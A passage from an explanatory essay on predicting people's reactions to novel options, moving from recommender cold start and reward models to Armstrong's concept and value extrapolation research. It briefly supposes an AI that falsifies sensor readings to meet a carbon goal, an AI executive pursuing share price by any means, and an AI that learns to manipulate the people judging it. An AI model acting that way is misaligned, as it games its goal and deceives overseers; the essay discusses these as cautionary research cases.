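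Gudmundsson and colleagues made broader changes at Pinterest, improving every stage of the system from 2024 onwards and comparing it with versions that lacked the changes. Engagement with new items that still had little data rose by 37% on the home page, 27% on the page of related images and 13% in search. On the related-images page, the simple bonus for uncertainty added only about 3%, and a more elaborate version added another 5%. Better item features in the ranking model added 19%, and a separate pool of promising new items added 17%. Much of the benefit thus came from predicting better before items were tried on users, which reduces the trial and error a system needs.

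Pinterest also measured the value of new items by limiting one group of users to items created before the experiment began. The other group could see new items too, but the engineers removed an equal number of items at random so that both groups had the same number to choose from. In the 2025 version, access to new items increased shopping sessions by 18.5%. The experiment also showed that exploration made results worse at first, but that later gains in how many people kept using the site outweighed the early loss.

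### When a bad trial cannot be undone

Trial and error works for recommenders because errors do little harm, trials are plentiful, and the system can withdraw an item. A bad video, for example, wastes a few seconds. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google divides billions of exploratory showings among millions of new items. Pinterest stops exploring an item once even an optimistic estimate of its appeal falls below a threshold.

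The calculation changes if a trial is permanent. Suppose Cai has 100 meals left to order, and the usual dish is worth 5 points each time. Dish D has a 30% chance of being worth 9 points and a 70% chance of being worth 1, so its average value is 3.4. If Cai can go back to the usual dish after one bad meal, trying dish D loses an average of 1.6 points on the first day. But if dish D turns out to be good, which has a 30% chance, Cai gains 4 points at each of the other 99 meals. That adds 118.8 points on average, so the trial gains about 117 overall. If Cai has to keep eating the first dish chosen, choosing dish D loses an average of 1.6 points a meal, or 160 in all.

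| | Average result of trying dish D | Chance of success needed to make it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Cai can go back after one meal | +117 | About 1% |
| The choice is permanent | −160 | 50% |

Cai's beliefs and tastes are the same in both rows, but a bad result is useful only in the first, where Cai can act on it. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to try the dish when Cai can go back, but not when the choice is permanent.

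The problem is worse if one bad trial ends the whole series. A platform that tries a million new items can tolerate some failures because the successes outweigh them. But if each item had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%, and no number of successful items would make up for it.

In the earlier example, subtracting the bonus instead of adding it would start dish D at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and give dish A 0.47, so the restaurant would never serve dish D. Subtracting is sensible if dish D might poison someone, but as a general rule it would exclude every new option, however good. Refusing can also be permanent if the opportunity doesn't come again. Where possible, it is better to wait and learn more. If Cai could put off the permanent choice for one meal and find out in the meantime how good dish D is, waiting would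 be worth almost as much as a reversible trial.

### Substitutes for a real trial

A small pilot is the closest substitute, and for many options the best one. It limits the harm and still gives real reactions. The limited market trials mentioned earlier helped forecast sales to other groups of customers. But a pilot is informative only if the small version resembles the full one, and the platforms' experiments show two ways the resemblance can fail.

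A short pilot can mislead because effects change over time. One at Pinterest would have found the early downside of exploration and missed the later benefit. A pilot can also mislead because isolating part of a system changes how it works. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a two-month experiment that gave some viewers posts from a smaller share of creators. These viewers engaged less with new posts and slightly more with established ones, purely because they had fewer new posts to choose from. Some outcomes can't be tested on a small scale. We can't learn what happens when everyone uses a technology by giving it to a hundred people, and a pilot of something that spreads may not stay small.

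Simulation avoids the harm altogether, and it can predict physical or economic consequences well. It is much worse at predicting preferences, because a simulated person's reactions depend on what the designers put in. Zhao and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where the new item succeeded 1% of the time and the best old one 9%. Their method earned up to 9.5% more than the usual one, which shows that it limits the harm from a bad item. The simulation couldn't show how often new items are bad, because the researchers had chosen that figure. If we use a model of people's values to simulate their reactions to an unprecedented outcome, the simulation will repeat any mistake in the model.

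We can also describe the outcome to real people and ask what they think. This is cheap, does no lasting harm and can reveal objections nobody had considered. But their answers depend on how we describe it, and Alexander's survey suggests that what people say they will do is a less reliable guide when the option is unfamiliar.

For an irreversible choice, these answers are more useful as a reason to stop than as permission to go ahead. If people wrongly reject an option, we can usually ask again with a better description, but we may not be able to correct the mistake if they wrongly approve it.

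## Reward models as predictors of preference

The comparison between recommenders and AI systems is partly literal, because developers already train chatbots with models that predict which responses people will prefer. These models, called reward models, give a score to a response to a given prompt. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

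### Learning a score from choices

The training data are choices. A person sees a prompt x and two responses, and picks the better one. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give the usual formula, which comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If r(x, y) is the score of response y, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

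Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. This is the logit model from the BART forecasts with only two options. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

Σ log(1 + exp[r(x, y_rejected) − r(x, y_chosen)])

A typical reward model first turns the prompt and response into an embedding e(x, y), often thousands of numbers long. The score, r(x, y) = v·e(x, y), is the dot product of the embedding and a list of weights v. Suppose the embedding had just two numbers, for detail and formality, and someone chose a response at (2, 0) over one at (1, 1). If the weights start at zero, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.5, so the error is 0.5. With a step size of 1, training adds the error times the difference between the two embeddings, (1, −1), to the weights. The weights become (0.5, −0.5), and the predicted probability rises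 to 0.73.

A reward model is therefore in effect a content-based recommender for text. Its score has the same form as the prediction for dish D from the menu, and it can score a response as soon as someone writes it, because every text has an embedding. It can also score a text unlike anything in its training data, but a reader can't tell from the score that it is a guess.

### Treating each person as a mixture

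Unlike the restaurant's recommender, an ordinary reward model uses the same weights for everyone. If one person prefers a formal response and another prefers a casual one, a model trained on both people's choices gives the two responses about the same score, which suits neither person (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*).

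LoRe solves this by borrowing from collaborative filtering. It computes several scores for each response, R(x, y), using reward functions that everyone shares. Each person u then has a list of weights w_u:

r_u(x, y) = w_u·R(x, y), where R(x, y) = A e(x, y)

A is a table of learned numbers that converts the embedding into the shared scores. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so each person's reward function is a weighted average of the shared ones.

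Suppose there are two shared reward functions, one for brevity and one for detail. Response 1 scores 3 for brevity and 0 for detail, and response 2 scores 1 and 2. Someone with weights (0.8, 0.2) values response 1 at 2.4 and response 2 at 1.2, so they have a 77% chance of choosing response 1. Someone with weights (0.2, 0.8) values them at 0.6 and 1.8, and has a 77% chance of choosing response 2.

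Ordinary matrix factorization would need a separate column for every possible response, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 to the power of 2,048 different responses of 2,048 tokens. LoRe instead computes a response's factors from its text, as the hybrid recommender computed sweetness and spice from a list of ingredients.

To predict a new person's preferences, the system keeps A fixed and finds the weights that best explain a few of their choices. If the person picks response 2 once, the best-fitting weights are (0, 1), which is far too confident an estimate from one choice. Lee and colleagues instead estimate a range of plausible tastes for each person and narrow it as the person makes more choices.

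*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) mixes ideal points instead of reward functions. An ideal point is the combination of qualities a person likes best, and the model predicts that they will prefer whichever option is closer to it. Suppose one typical diner likes a spice level of 0 best and another likes 3 best. Someone who is two-thirds like the mild diner and one-third like the hot one has an ideal level of 1, so they prefer a dish at level 1 to one at level 0 or 2. A fixed weight for spice can't represent this preference for a moderate level.

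### Results on new people

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on pairs of images with added colour filters, using two simulated groups who liked different colours. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single shared reward model. But on real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy stayed between 59.2% and 59.7% whether the model had one, five or ten typical people to mix, both for people in the training data and for new ones. The test gave all the new people the same average ideal point, so they could not have benefited much, but the people in the training data had their own ideal points.

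The researchers suspect that the data contained little real disagreement, because companies and laboratories often give data labelers strict instructions. In one set of image choices, people disagreed about only 701 of 12,487 pairs.

LoRe's published results looked much better. One test used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. Given about four examples from each of 643 new people, LoRe predicted 71.0% of their choices, compared with 61.0% for a single shared reward model.

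Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) later found an error in LoRe's released code, which they report in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, so the rejected responses had brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could pick the preferred response by this difference in punctuation. When they fixed the error, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model that LoRe starts from. Their correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the error also affected the published figures.

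They then tried their own method, which splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They tested it on 200 people from a dataset called Community Alignment, half of whom had made at least 225 choices. The original reward model predicted 64% of choices correctly, the corrected LoRe about 61%, and the new method about 67%. But removing the personal parts changed the new method's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For 60 new people, learning a personal part from 5 to 50 choices never did better than the shared part alone, and with only five choices it did 1.2 points worse.

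The method can detect personal tastes when they are strong enough. For simulated people with conflicting preferences, personal weights predicted 91% of choices and shared weights only 52%. So the personal differences in the real data may be weak, or the embeddings may not represent them in a form the method can use. In CAPE and the Netflix ratings, too, much of the accuracy came from knowing what people like in general.

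Other studies report gains from personalization. Lee and colleagues say their method beats LoRe and several others for new people on three datasets, including PRISM, but they published this comparison before the correction. In a cold-start test in *P-GenRM* (2026), a small personalized model had an average rank correlation of 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a general model about thirty times larger. The personalized model led by 0.057 in two of the three subject areas and trailed by the same amount in the third, so its overall lead is weak evidence that personalization helps.

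Even if it worked perfectly, this kind of borrowing would solve user cold start but not item cold start, the problem in the example of Ana and the grapefruit. A few choices can place a new person among familiar ones, but the prediction for a new response still depends on the shared functions that score its text. If none of those functions detects some important quality of the response, no mixture of them can predict how people will react to that quality.

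### What fills the gaps

In the restaurant example, the penalty gave a weight of zero to any attribute nobody had tasted. A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so it can instead fill such gaps with what it learned from its original training text.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love".

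The researchers then trained new reward models from both families on identical choices. With about 77,000 choices, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. The two families became similar only with roughly 100,000 choices or more, and models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. One-word answers are a narrow test, but they are informative about new cases because they are probably unlike most of the responses in the training data. Two developers could use the same human judgements and still get reward models that score an outcome differently when it trades freedom against closeness.

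The original training also affects which texts a model treats as similar, and so which old judgements it applies to a new case. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked whether it helps if the model's similarities match people's. They started with a standard formula for predicting the ratings of new actions:

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

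Here y lists people's ratings of the old actions, K holds the similarities among those actions, and K* holds the similarities between the old actions and the new ones. Suppose people rate two old actions −10 and −30, where 0 is neutral, and the two actions' similarity to each other is 0.2. If a new action has a similarity of 0.6 to both, its predicted rating is −20. If the model wrongly estimates that similarity as 0.15, the prediction is −5. Even a terrible action gets a predicted rating of 0 if it has no similarity to any rated action.

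Wynn and colleagues showed, under simplifying assumptions, that the error grows as the model's similarities depart from people's, and that mistakes in K* matter more than mistakes in K. Their simulations supported this. When they corrupted the similarities, the agent chose worse actions, and with enough corruption it did worse than an agent that ignored similarity.

They then collected people's judgements of 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. An agent used a language model's similarities to learn from feedback on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Across 20 language models, the agent did better on the unseen actions when the model's similarities matched people's more closely. This held for nine of the ten qualities the researchers tested, including morality, honesty and fairness. The exception was how difficult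 an action is, perhaps because difficulty depends on a person's own abilities.

The language models also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't prove that human-like similarity caused the improvement, though the simulations support that explanation. The raters were all English speakers in the United States, and the 50 actions all came from one category of an ethics dataset and were easy for people to understand and rate. People might misjudge what an unprecedented outcome resembles, and a model that copied their judgment would make the same mistake.

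### Accuracy outside the training data

Earlier tests found moderate drops in performance on unfamiliar material. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes one in which replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. In another, a model trained to check mathematical reasoning carried over to physics and chemistry but did worse in psychology and history.

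In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could adapt to what each request calls for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, then four versions of the request, each suited to only one of the responses. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suited a terse, formal response, while a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop suited a casual, wordy one. The best score was 70.0% for choosing between two responses and 49.3% for choosing among four, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since language models wrote it and people checked only a fifth of the tasks.

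Accuracy can fall much further when a task needs finer judgement. *Position* (2026) reports tests of three reward models for robots. On simple tasks such as picking up and placing objects, the models ranked attempts correctly 72% to 77% of the time. On tasks that needed careful coordination or had unstated constraints, their accuracy was close to chance. They also gave rising rewards throughout videos of failed attempts, apparently because they had learned to reward signs of progress that usually accompany success.

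But accuracy doesn't always fall on unfamiliar material. On one task in *SoliReward* (2025), a reward model for generated video was right 78.5% of the time on material like its training data and 80.1% on material from elsewhere, though that material may have been easier. The kind of change also matters. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies implicit reward models, which compute a score from the probabilities that a language model gives to a response. They performed worse than ordinary reward models when the wording changed, but as well or better when the subject changed. Good results on one kind of change are therefore weak evidence about another.

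According to *Relic* (2025), reward models trained on English often work in other languages, but those trained on widely used languages are often unreliable in Indian languages with little available text. Training on more languages seems to help. *mR3* (Wijaya and Winata, 2025) describes a reward model trained on 72 languages, and human raters preferred its reasoning even in some languages missing from its training data.

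### Learning the value or the style

A model can also fit every past choice but learn the wrong reason for them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who explain the options carefully. These doctors all happen to be family medicine specialists. An assistant might learn to recommend family doctors, including ones who don't explain the options.

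Their test creates such coincidences on purpose. It gives a language model a person's past choices, in which a value always goes with a superficial feature, and then has the model predict a choice in which the two no longer go together.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Past choices (the person always picks A) | Avoids harm, formal language | Promotes justice, informal language |
| New choice | Avoids harm, informal language | Promotes justice, formal language |

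Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta predicted the option with the preferred value only 30% of the time. Giving them 40 past choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 25%.

The past choices fit both explanations equally well, as with the bitter herb in every spicy dish at the restaurant, so these predictions aren't necessarily mistakes. The test measures which explanation a model uses by default. But even when the researchers told the models to follow the deeper value, the figure rose only to 33%. The models did well when told which values the options represented, so their main difficulty seems to be working out the value from the choices. The newest model tested dates from April 2025, and today's models may do better. Because the test gave the models examples in a prompt, it doesn't directly show what a reward model would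 learn from a large set of choices.

*GIFT* (2026) proposes a remedy for robots, basing the reward on the person's broader intention instead of on details that happened to accompany it in training. This resembles de Font-Reaulx's proposal to reason from people's aims, and it also depends on identifying those aims correctly.

### Who supplies the right answer

Most of these tests involve fairly mild novelty. Zhou and Li's responses combine five levels of each of five familiar qualities, and the tests on languages mostly put familiar questions into different words. Even Wynn and colleagues' unseen actions came from the same category as the ones the agent had learned from. A good score on such tests would suggest that a reward model can handle new combinations, but it would be little evidence that the model can handle levels outside the observed range or qualities that have never varied.

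The tests also need correct answers, which come from someone who understood the new case well enough to judge it or designed it to have a correct answer. A person can watch a robot drop a cup and see that it failed, even if the reward model has never encountered that kind of failure. But people may not know how they would judge an outcome that nobody has experienced, so they may not be able to tell when a prediction about it is wrong.

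We can detect some errors in reward models without knowing the right score. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares the scores that reward models and other AI judges gave to the same material in 23 languages, using professional translations. The judges tended to give higher scores in languages with less available text. Since the content was the same, some of these scores must be wrong. We could similarly check predictions about an unprecedented outcome by describing it in several equivalent ways or by comparing reward models built on different language models. If the scores disagree, at least one is wrong, but even scores that agree could all be wrong.

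## When the description itself stops working

Every method so far needs a description of the option, such as a menu listing, a product title or an embedding, and assumes that the words or numbers in it keep their old meaning. The pill that leaves people feeling they have eaten well breaks this assumption. Sweet dishes have always both tasted sweet and given diners the contentment that follows sweet food, and the menu covers both with one sweetness score because nobody had a reason to separate them. The pill provides the contentment without the taste, so its score could be 1 or 0, depending on which of the two "sweetness" is taken to mean.

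Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who work on AI alignment, call this kind of failure model splintering. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, argue that outside mathematics, every human concept stands for a collection of features that usually occur together. When the features come apart, the concept no longer fits properly. They use four related terms:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
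|---|---|---|
| Model splintering | Conditions change so much that old concepts stop being valid | People once defined death as the heart stopping. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons |
| Value splintering | A goal or preference becomes invalid because its concepts have splintered | An AI has the goal of lowering carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors, and learns to falsify the readings |
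| Concept extrapolation | Extending a concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible | Redefining death as brain death |
| Value extrapolation | Concept extrapolation when the concept is a value or goal | Extending the carbon dioxide goal so that it concerns the air, whatever the sensors show |

Some concepts have only one reasonable extension. In the 2022 interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong told Filan that energy has a clear successor in the physics that came after relativity. The everyday idea of heat has at least two successors, the physicist's temperature and the sensation of warmth.

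Values are harder to extend than scientific concepts because observations can't show which extension is right. Armstrong's *Value generalisation 2* (2026) points out that an AI could drop the concept of a human from its picture of the world if it made equally good predictions using atoms. We would not want it to drop humans from its values.

### Revising a catalogue

A restaurant can deal with the pill by replacing its menu's sweetness column with two columns, one for taste and one for contentment. Cai gave dish A, which is purely sweet, a 3. That could be 3 points for the taste and none for the contentment, or 1 for the taste and 2 for the contentment, so Cai's rating of a pill that reproduces only the contentment could be anything from 0 to 3, even if Cai dislikes neither. Once Cai tries the pill and gives it a 2, the staff can infer that the taste is worth 1 point.

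The next rating tests the revision. If the kitchen makes a sweet drink that leaves no contentment afterwards, the new columns predict that Cai will give it a 1. If Cai gives it a −2, the staff have missed something and must revise the menu again.

People revise categories outside restaurants too. Franklin and colleagues note that parliaments spend much of their time clarifying concepts when new situations arise, and that dictionaries regularly update their definitions. The redefinition of death is a well-documented case, but it had no equivalent of Cai's rating. Doctors can measure whether a heart or a brain has stopped working, but no measurement shows which should count as death.

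### When people have no settled reaction

Armstrong's example of an AI chief executive shows how this could affect a prediction of human values. The developers train the AI to raise a company's share price, using examples of good and bad business decisions. The AI plans everything that follows. It switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, which act as companions and personal assistants and are grown partly from cloned human brain tissue. The company gives shareholders prototypes at its annual meeting. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes. The shareholders now own the only such bears in existence, and they gain popularity and status because the bears are good listeners and excellent at running their owners' social media accounts.

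Two concepts no longer have a single clear meaning here. The first is value to shareholders, which meant the share price in the training examples. The shares are now worthless, but the shareholders have gained something else. This is surprising but not morally puzzling, since we can try to compare what they gained with what they lost.

The second concerns the bears themselves. Most people have never considered whether it is acceptable to make such a creature. Armstrong is uneasy about the brain tissue, but notes that people have relationships with pets that are less sentient, and he could end up for or against depending on the details. Other people might think first of servants, or of the bears' capacity to suffer. Their verdict could depend on which of these came to mind first and on how they heard the story.

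Cai can find out what rating to give an untried dish by eating it, but for the bears, there may be no settled reaction to find.

Armstrong thinks people usually handle such cases without disaster. Hardly anyone would conclude, for example, that the AI should have hacked the stock ticker. This suggests that the AI should aim for one of the answers people could accept after some thought, instead of trying to predict a single correct rating. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, an essay an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, describes working out how concepts apply to unusual cases as part of what philosophers do.

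### Keeping more than one extension

*What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* summarises the proposed procedure in two steps. The AI keeps every extension of its goal that is consistent with its training, then chooses a safe one. Armstrong and Gorman developed the idea through the company Aligned AI.

The first test problem was to classify pictures of lions and huskies. In the training pictures, every lion is in a desert and every husky is in snow, so a classifier could get them all right using only the background.

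| Picture | Answer based on the animal | Answer based on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert (in training) | Lion | Lion |
| Husky in snow (in training) | Husky | Husky |
| Lion in snow (new) | Lion | Husky |
| Husky in desert (new) | Husky | Lion |

The procedure keeps both classifiers, and a picture on which they disagree is a sign that the concept has splintered.

In practice no system could keep every extension. Armstrong gives the example of pictures that show either a 0 above a 0 or a 1 above a 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit predicts the label equally well. New, unlabeled pictures help narrow down which features to consider. If some of them show a 0 above a 1, the system needs to distinguish the top digit from the bottom one, but it can still treat the curves within each digit as a unit.

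*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). ACE trains two classifiers to label the original pictures correctly. It then finds the unlabelled pictures on which the classifiers already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently about those pictures.

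Suppose the first classifier gives a picture of a lion in snow a 60% chance of being a lion, and the second gives it 30%. The probability that the first labels it "lion" and the second labels it "husky" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. For a lion in the desert, with chances of 95% and 90%, this probability is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. ACE therefore picks the lion in snow and trains the first classifier towards "lion" and the second towards "husky". The training loss for this picture is −ln 0.6 − ln 0.7 = 0.87, and it approaches zero as both classifiers become more certain of these labels. ACE does the same, with the labels swapped, for pictures where the first classifier leans towards "husky" and the second towards "lion".

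The user has to tell ACE the minimum share of new pictures on which the two concepts disagree. If the true share is 10% and the user sets the minimum at 50%, then for every 100 pictures, training forces the classifiers to disagree on 40 that they should agree on.

Two other methods make stronger assumptions about how often the concepts disagree. Daniels and colleagues found that DivDis, from Lee et al.'s *Diversify and Disambiguate*, works best when the concepts disagree about half the time. D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), works best when they always disagree. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification*, an independent study, also found that such methods are highly sensitive to the mix of unlabelled data.

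All these methods need examples of the new situation, even if nobody has labelled them. We can photograph a lion in snow, but we can't collect examples of an outcome that has never happened. Aligned AI hopes eventually to detect when features that used to occur together no longer do, from a single image or from a hypothetical one that the AI predicts. An AI that relied on predicted examples would notice this only if it predicted examples in which the features occurred separately.

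### What the experiments achieved

Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation* uses pictures of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" on them and the others always have "SAD". The task is to learn one classifier for expressions and another for words. Classifiers that behave mostly at random can score 0.75. Aligned AI's method scored 0.925 when the word and the expression conflicted in 10% of the unlabelled pictures.

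*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on an agent that acts. The agent plays a simple platform game, also called CoinRun, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the rewards equally well. The researchers then tested each agent on 50,000 new levels with the coin placed at random.

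| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both possible goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the right goal | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent usually got the coin only when the coin happened to be on its way. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to collect the coin. ACE had received images from 50 of the new levels but no rewards from them. After a person chose the goal, the ACE agent also practised on levels with moved coins, which may explain part of its lead. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the published scores don't show how often obstacles were the reason.

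Daniels and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a set of pictures that usually show land birds on land and water birds on water, though the training data includes some exceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the birds, both overall and for the hardest combination of bird and background. It also gives the percentage of correct answers about the backgrounds.

| Method | Birds, overall | Birds, hardest combination | Backgrounds |
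|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 51.1 | 63.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 33.1 | 68.7 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| ACE, minimum share set at 10% | 88.9 | 53.9 | 74.0 |
| ACE, minimum share set at 50% | 92.8 | 70.9 | 90.7 |

On birds, the better version of ACE was only slightly ahead of DivDis, by a margin within the variation between runs. It had a clearer advantage in learning the background as a separate concept. In the main comparison, across six other datasets, the researchers used the correct test answers to decide which classifier stood for which concept. Those scores therefore show whether a method found the right concepts, not whether it could have chosen between them.

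Another of their tests is closer to the carbon dioxide example. A model learns only from cases where sensors report outcomes correctly, then has to recognise cases where someone has tampered with the sensors. One specialised method did best on both datasets, but ACE came within 1% of it on one of them while using less information.

The published results thus come from pictures, a platform game and fairly small language models. Armstrong now calls the goal value generalisation, which is broader than de Font-Reaulx's problem of the same name because the concepts can change too. In 2026 Armstrong was looking for collaborators and funding, and leaning towards starting a company. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) lists results the project still has to produce, including rigorous solutions to three parts of the problem: recognising when a situation is new in a way that matters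 to the AI's values, working out which concepts apply, and reaching a good decision. Armstrong expects success to make AI systems more capable as well, since the same skill would help them understand the world.

### Being cautious between extensions

Once the AI has several extensions, it can look for an action that does fairly well on all of them. Suppose an AI has learned from videos of happy people, and can't tell whether its goal is happy people or videos of them. It has a budget of 100. Making one person happy costs 1 and making a video costs 0.01. If it maximises the number of happy people plus the number of videos, it produces 10,000 videos and no happy people. If it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two numbers instead, each additional video is worth less than the one before, and it does best by spending half the budget on each, which gives 50 happy people and 5,000 videos.

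Averaging the possible extensions doesn't work when one counts as good what another counts as bad. In Filan's example, someone wants a high bank balance, but their past choices also fit a preference for a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low balance afterward. Once it reaches that length, the two preferences average to zero. The blockchain grows almost every day, so an AI can always find some respect in which today is unprecedented.

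Armstrong replies that human values rarely reverse for no reason, and that people would say they don't want theirs to. An extension that reverses a preference would also tend to cancel out with an equally odd one that strengthens it. But this assumes the AI already has a sensible way to weight odd extensions, a difficulty Armstrong compares to the general problem of learning from experience. Armstrong also describes cautious averaging as a placeholder for a fuller method.

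Caution doesn't always mean doing nothing. Suppose an AI decides not to make the bears, but its company hires someone who will spend their salary making them. The AI must then decide how much to sacrifice to prevent the bears from being made.

### Asking people who may not understand the question

The AI can also ask which extension people meant. As Aligned AI points out, one answer can give the AI much more information than one label, because the answer selects a whole classifier. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman trained a classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark ones, and it learned to detect brightness. Their method found a second classifier, and a person could tell which of the two detected tanks from just the two images on which they disagreed most.

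Asking people about the plans of a very capable AI is harder. There may be too many doubtful cases for them to review, and nobody may understand the concepts that no longer coincide. People can compare two pictures at a glance, but there may be no way to picture an abstract concept inside an AI.

*Value generalisation theory of change*, also by Armstrong, argues that the idea of an informed, uncoerced answer can itself splinter. A list of the future positions of every atom would be accurate but useless to us. A summary has to leave things out, and deciding what matters is a value judgement. For example, an AI that has concluded that insects don't suffer would still have to decide whether to mention what its plan would do to them.

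Armstrong accepts that asking people is only a stopgap, and wants the AI eventually to extend the idea of an informed answer as well. That would reduce the burden on reviewers, but it relies on the AI's ability to extend ideas, which their answers were meant to check. Even so, noticing a disagreement is useful if the AI can safely stop and wait.

### When every extension is wrong

The extensions can all be wrong in the same way, as reward models can be when their scores agree, and then nothing prompts the AI to stop. They can also disagree about something irrelevant. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may separate pictures by unrelated features while still fitting the training labels. Two classifiers may also be too few if a concept splits in several ways.

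Armstrong thinks that finding the right extension is harder than choosing it, but that an AI with a good picture of the world would have a head start. The happiness of real people explains videos of happy people fairly simply, and far better than share prices or the moons of Jupiter do. Armstrong strongly believes this but has not proved it.

An informal test in *Value generalisation 2* shows how a model can leave out the right answer. According to an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong gave Claude 5 Fable, an Anthropic model, a disguised version of this story in which someone grabs a "fellow" by the neck and argues that he is too small, pale and stupid to be human. The model replied that the fellow was human, and it mentioned Diogenes but not the possibility that the fellow was a chicken.

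This was a single prompt, which Armstrong had written to mislead, and many people would probably make the same mistake. One reader objected that Plato's audience could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words. Armstrong replied that describing a scene correctly is an unsolved problem, and cited self-driving cars, which still need human oversight because their AI can't reliably handle new situations.

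### Judging past changes in hindsight

Armstrong offers history as evidence that people can extend their values successfully. The American declaration that all men are created equal didn't originally lead to votes for women, but later generations extended the principle to them. But the people who call this extension a success already hold the extended value.

Armstrong also discusses contraception, a less comfortable example. It separated enjoying sex from having children, which people had previously valued together. Most people today may think it preserved what mattered, but some disagree, and a survey taken before contraception would probably have found mixed opinions. Armstrong accepts that we partly decide afterwards what our "true" values were, and claims only that people preserve something of their old values while adjusting them.

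This weaker claim is more plausible, but it makes history a poor test of how well an AI extends human values. If an AI changed people's values along with their circumstances, those people might also look back and approve.

### Extending a concept or idealising a person

Value extrapolation has a different starting point from coherent extrapolated volition, a similar-sounding proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's proposal starts with what people would want if they knew more, were smarter and had more self-control, so an AI would work out what these improved versions of us would think of the teddy bears. Armstrong's approach starts with how concepts such as "person", "servant" and "suffering" extend to a bear with human brain tissue.

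Extending a concept can begin without a theory of human psychology. The method for lions and huskies, for example, contains no information about people. To idealise a person, an AI must already have a concept of a person, which may itself need extending.

Armstrong also worries that idealisation could settle on bad values. Suppose each round makes Cai a little more consistent and a little less sympathetic. The final version might approve of things that would horrify Cai today, even though every step looked like an improvement. Armstrong thinks Yudkowsky's later version of the proposal is less vulnerable to this.

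The approaches become more similar when the AI has to choose among extensions. One option Armstrong described to Filan is an idealised form of human feedback, based on what people themselves would consider an improvement. The AI would then have to predict the judgement of people who don't exist, as it would under Yudkowsky's proposal.

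## Where the comparison with recommenders breaks down

A recommender succeeds if Cai gives dish D the rating it predicted. An AI that extends human values to unprecedented outcomes has a harder task in at least four ways. Its target is what people would endorse, which no rating measures directly. It can search for the option that scores highest, or even design one. The options it picks may change the people who judge them, and it may learn to manipulate those people. Recommenders have milder forms of all four problems, so they give some evidence of how serious the problems are, though a critic could use any of the four to argue that recommenders have little to teach us.

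### What people choose and what they endorse

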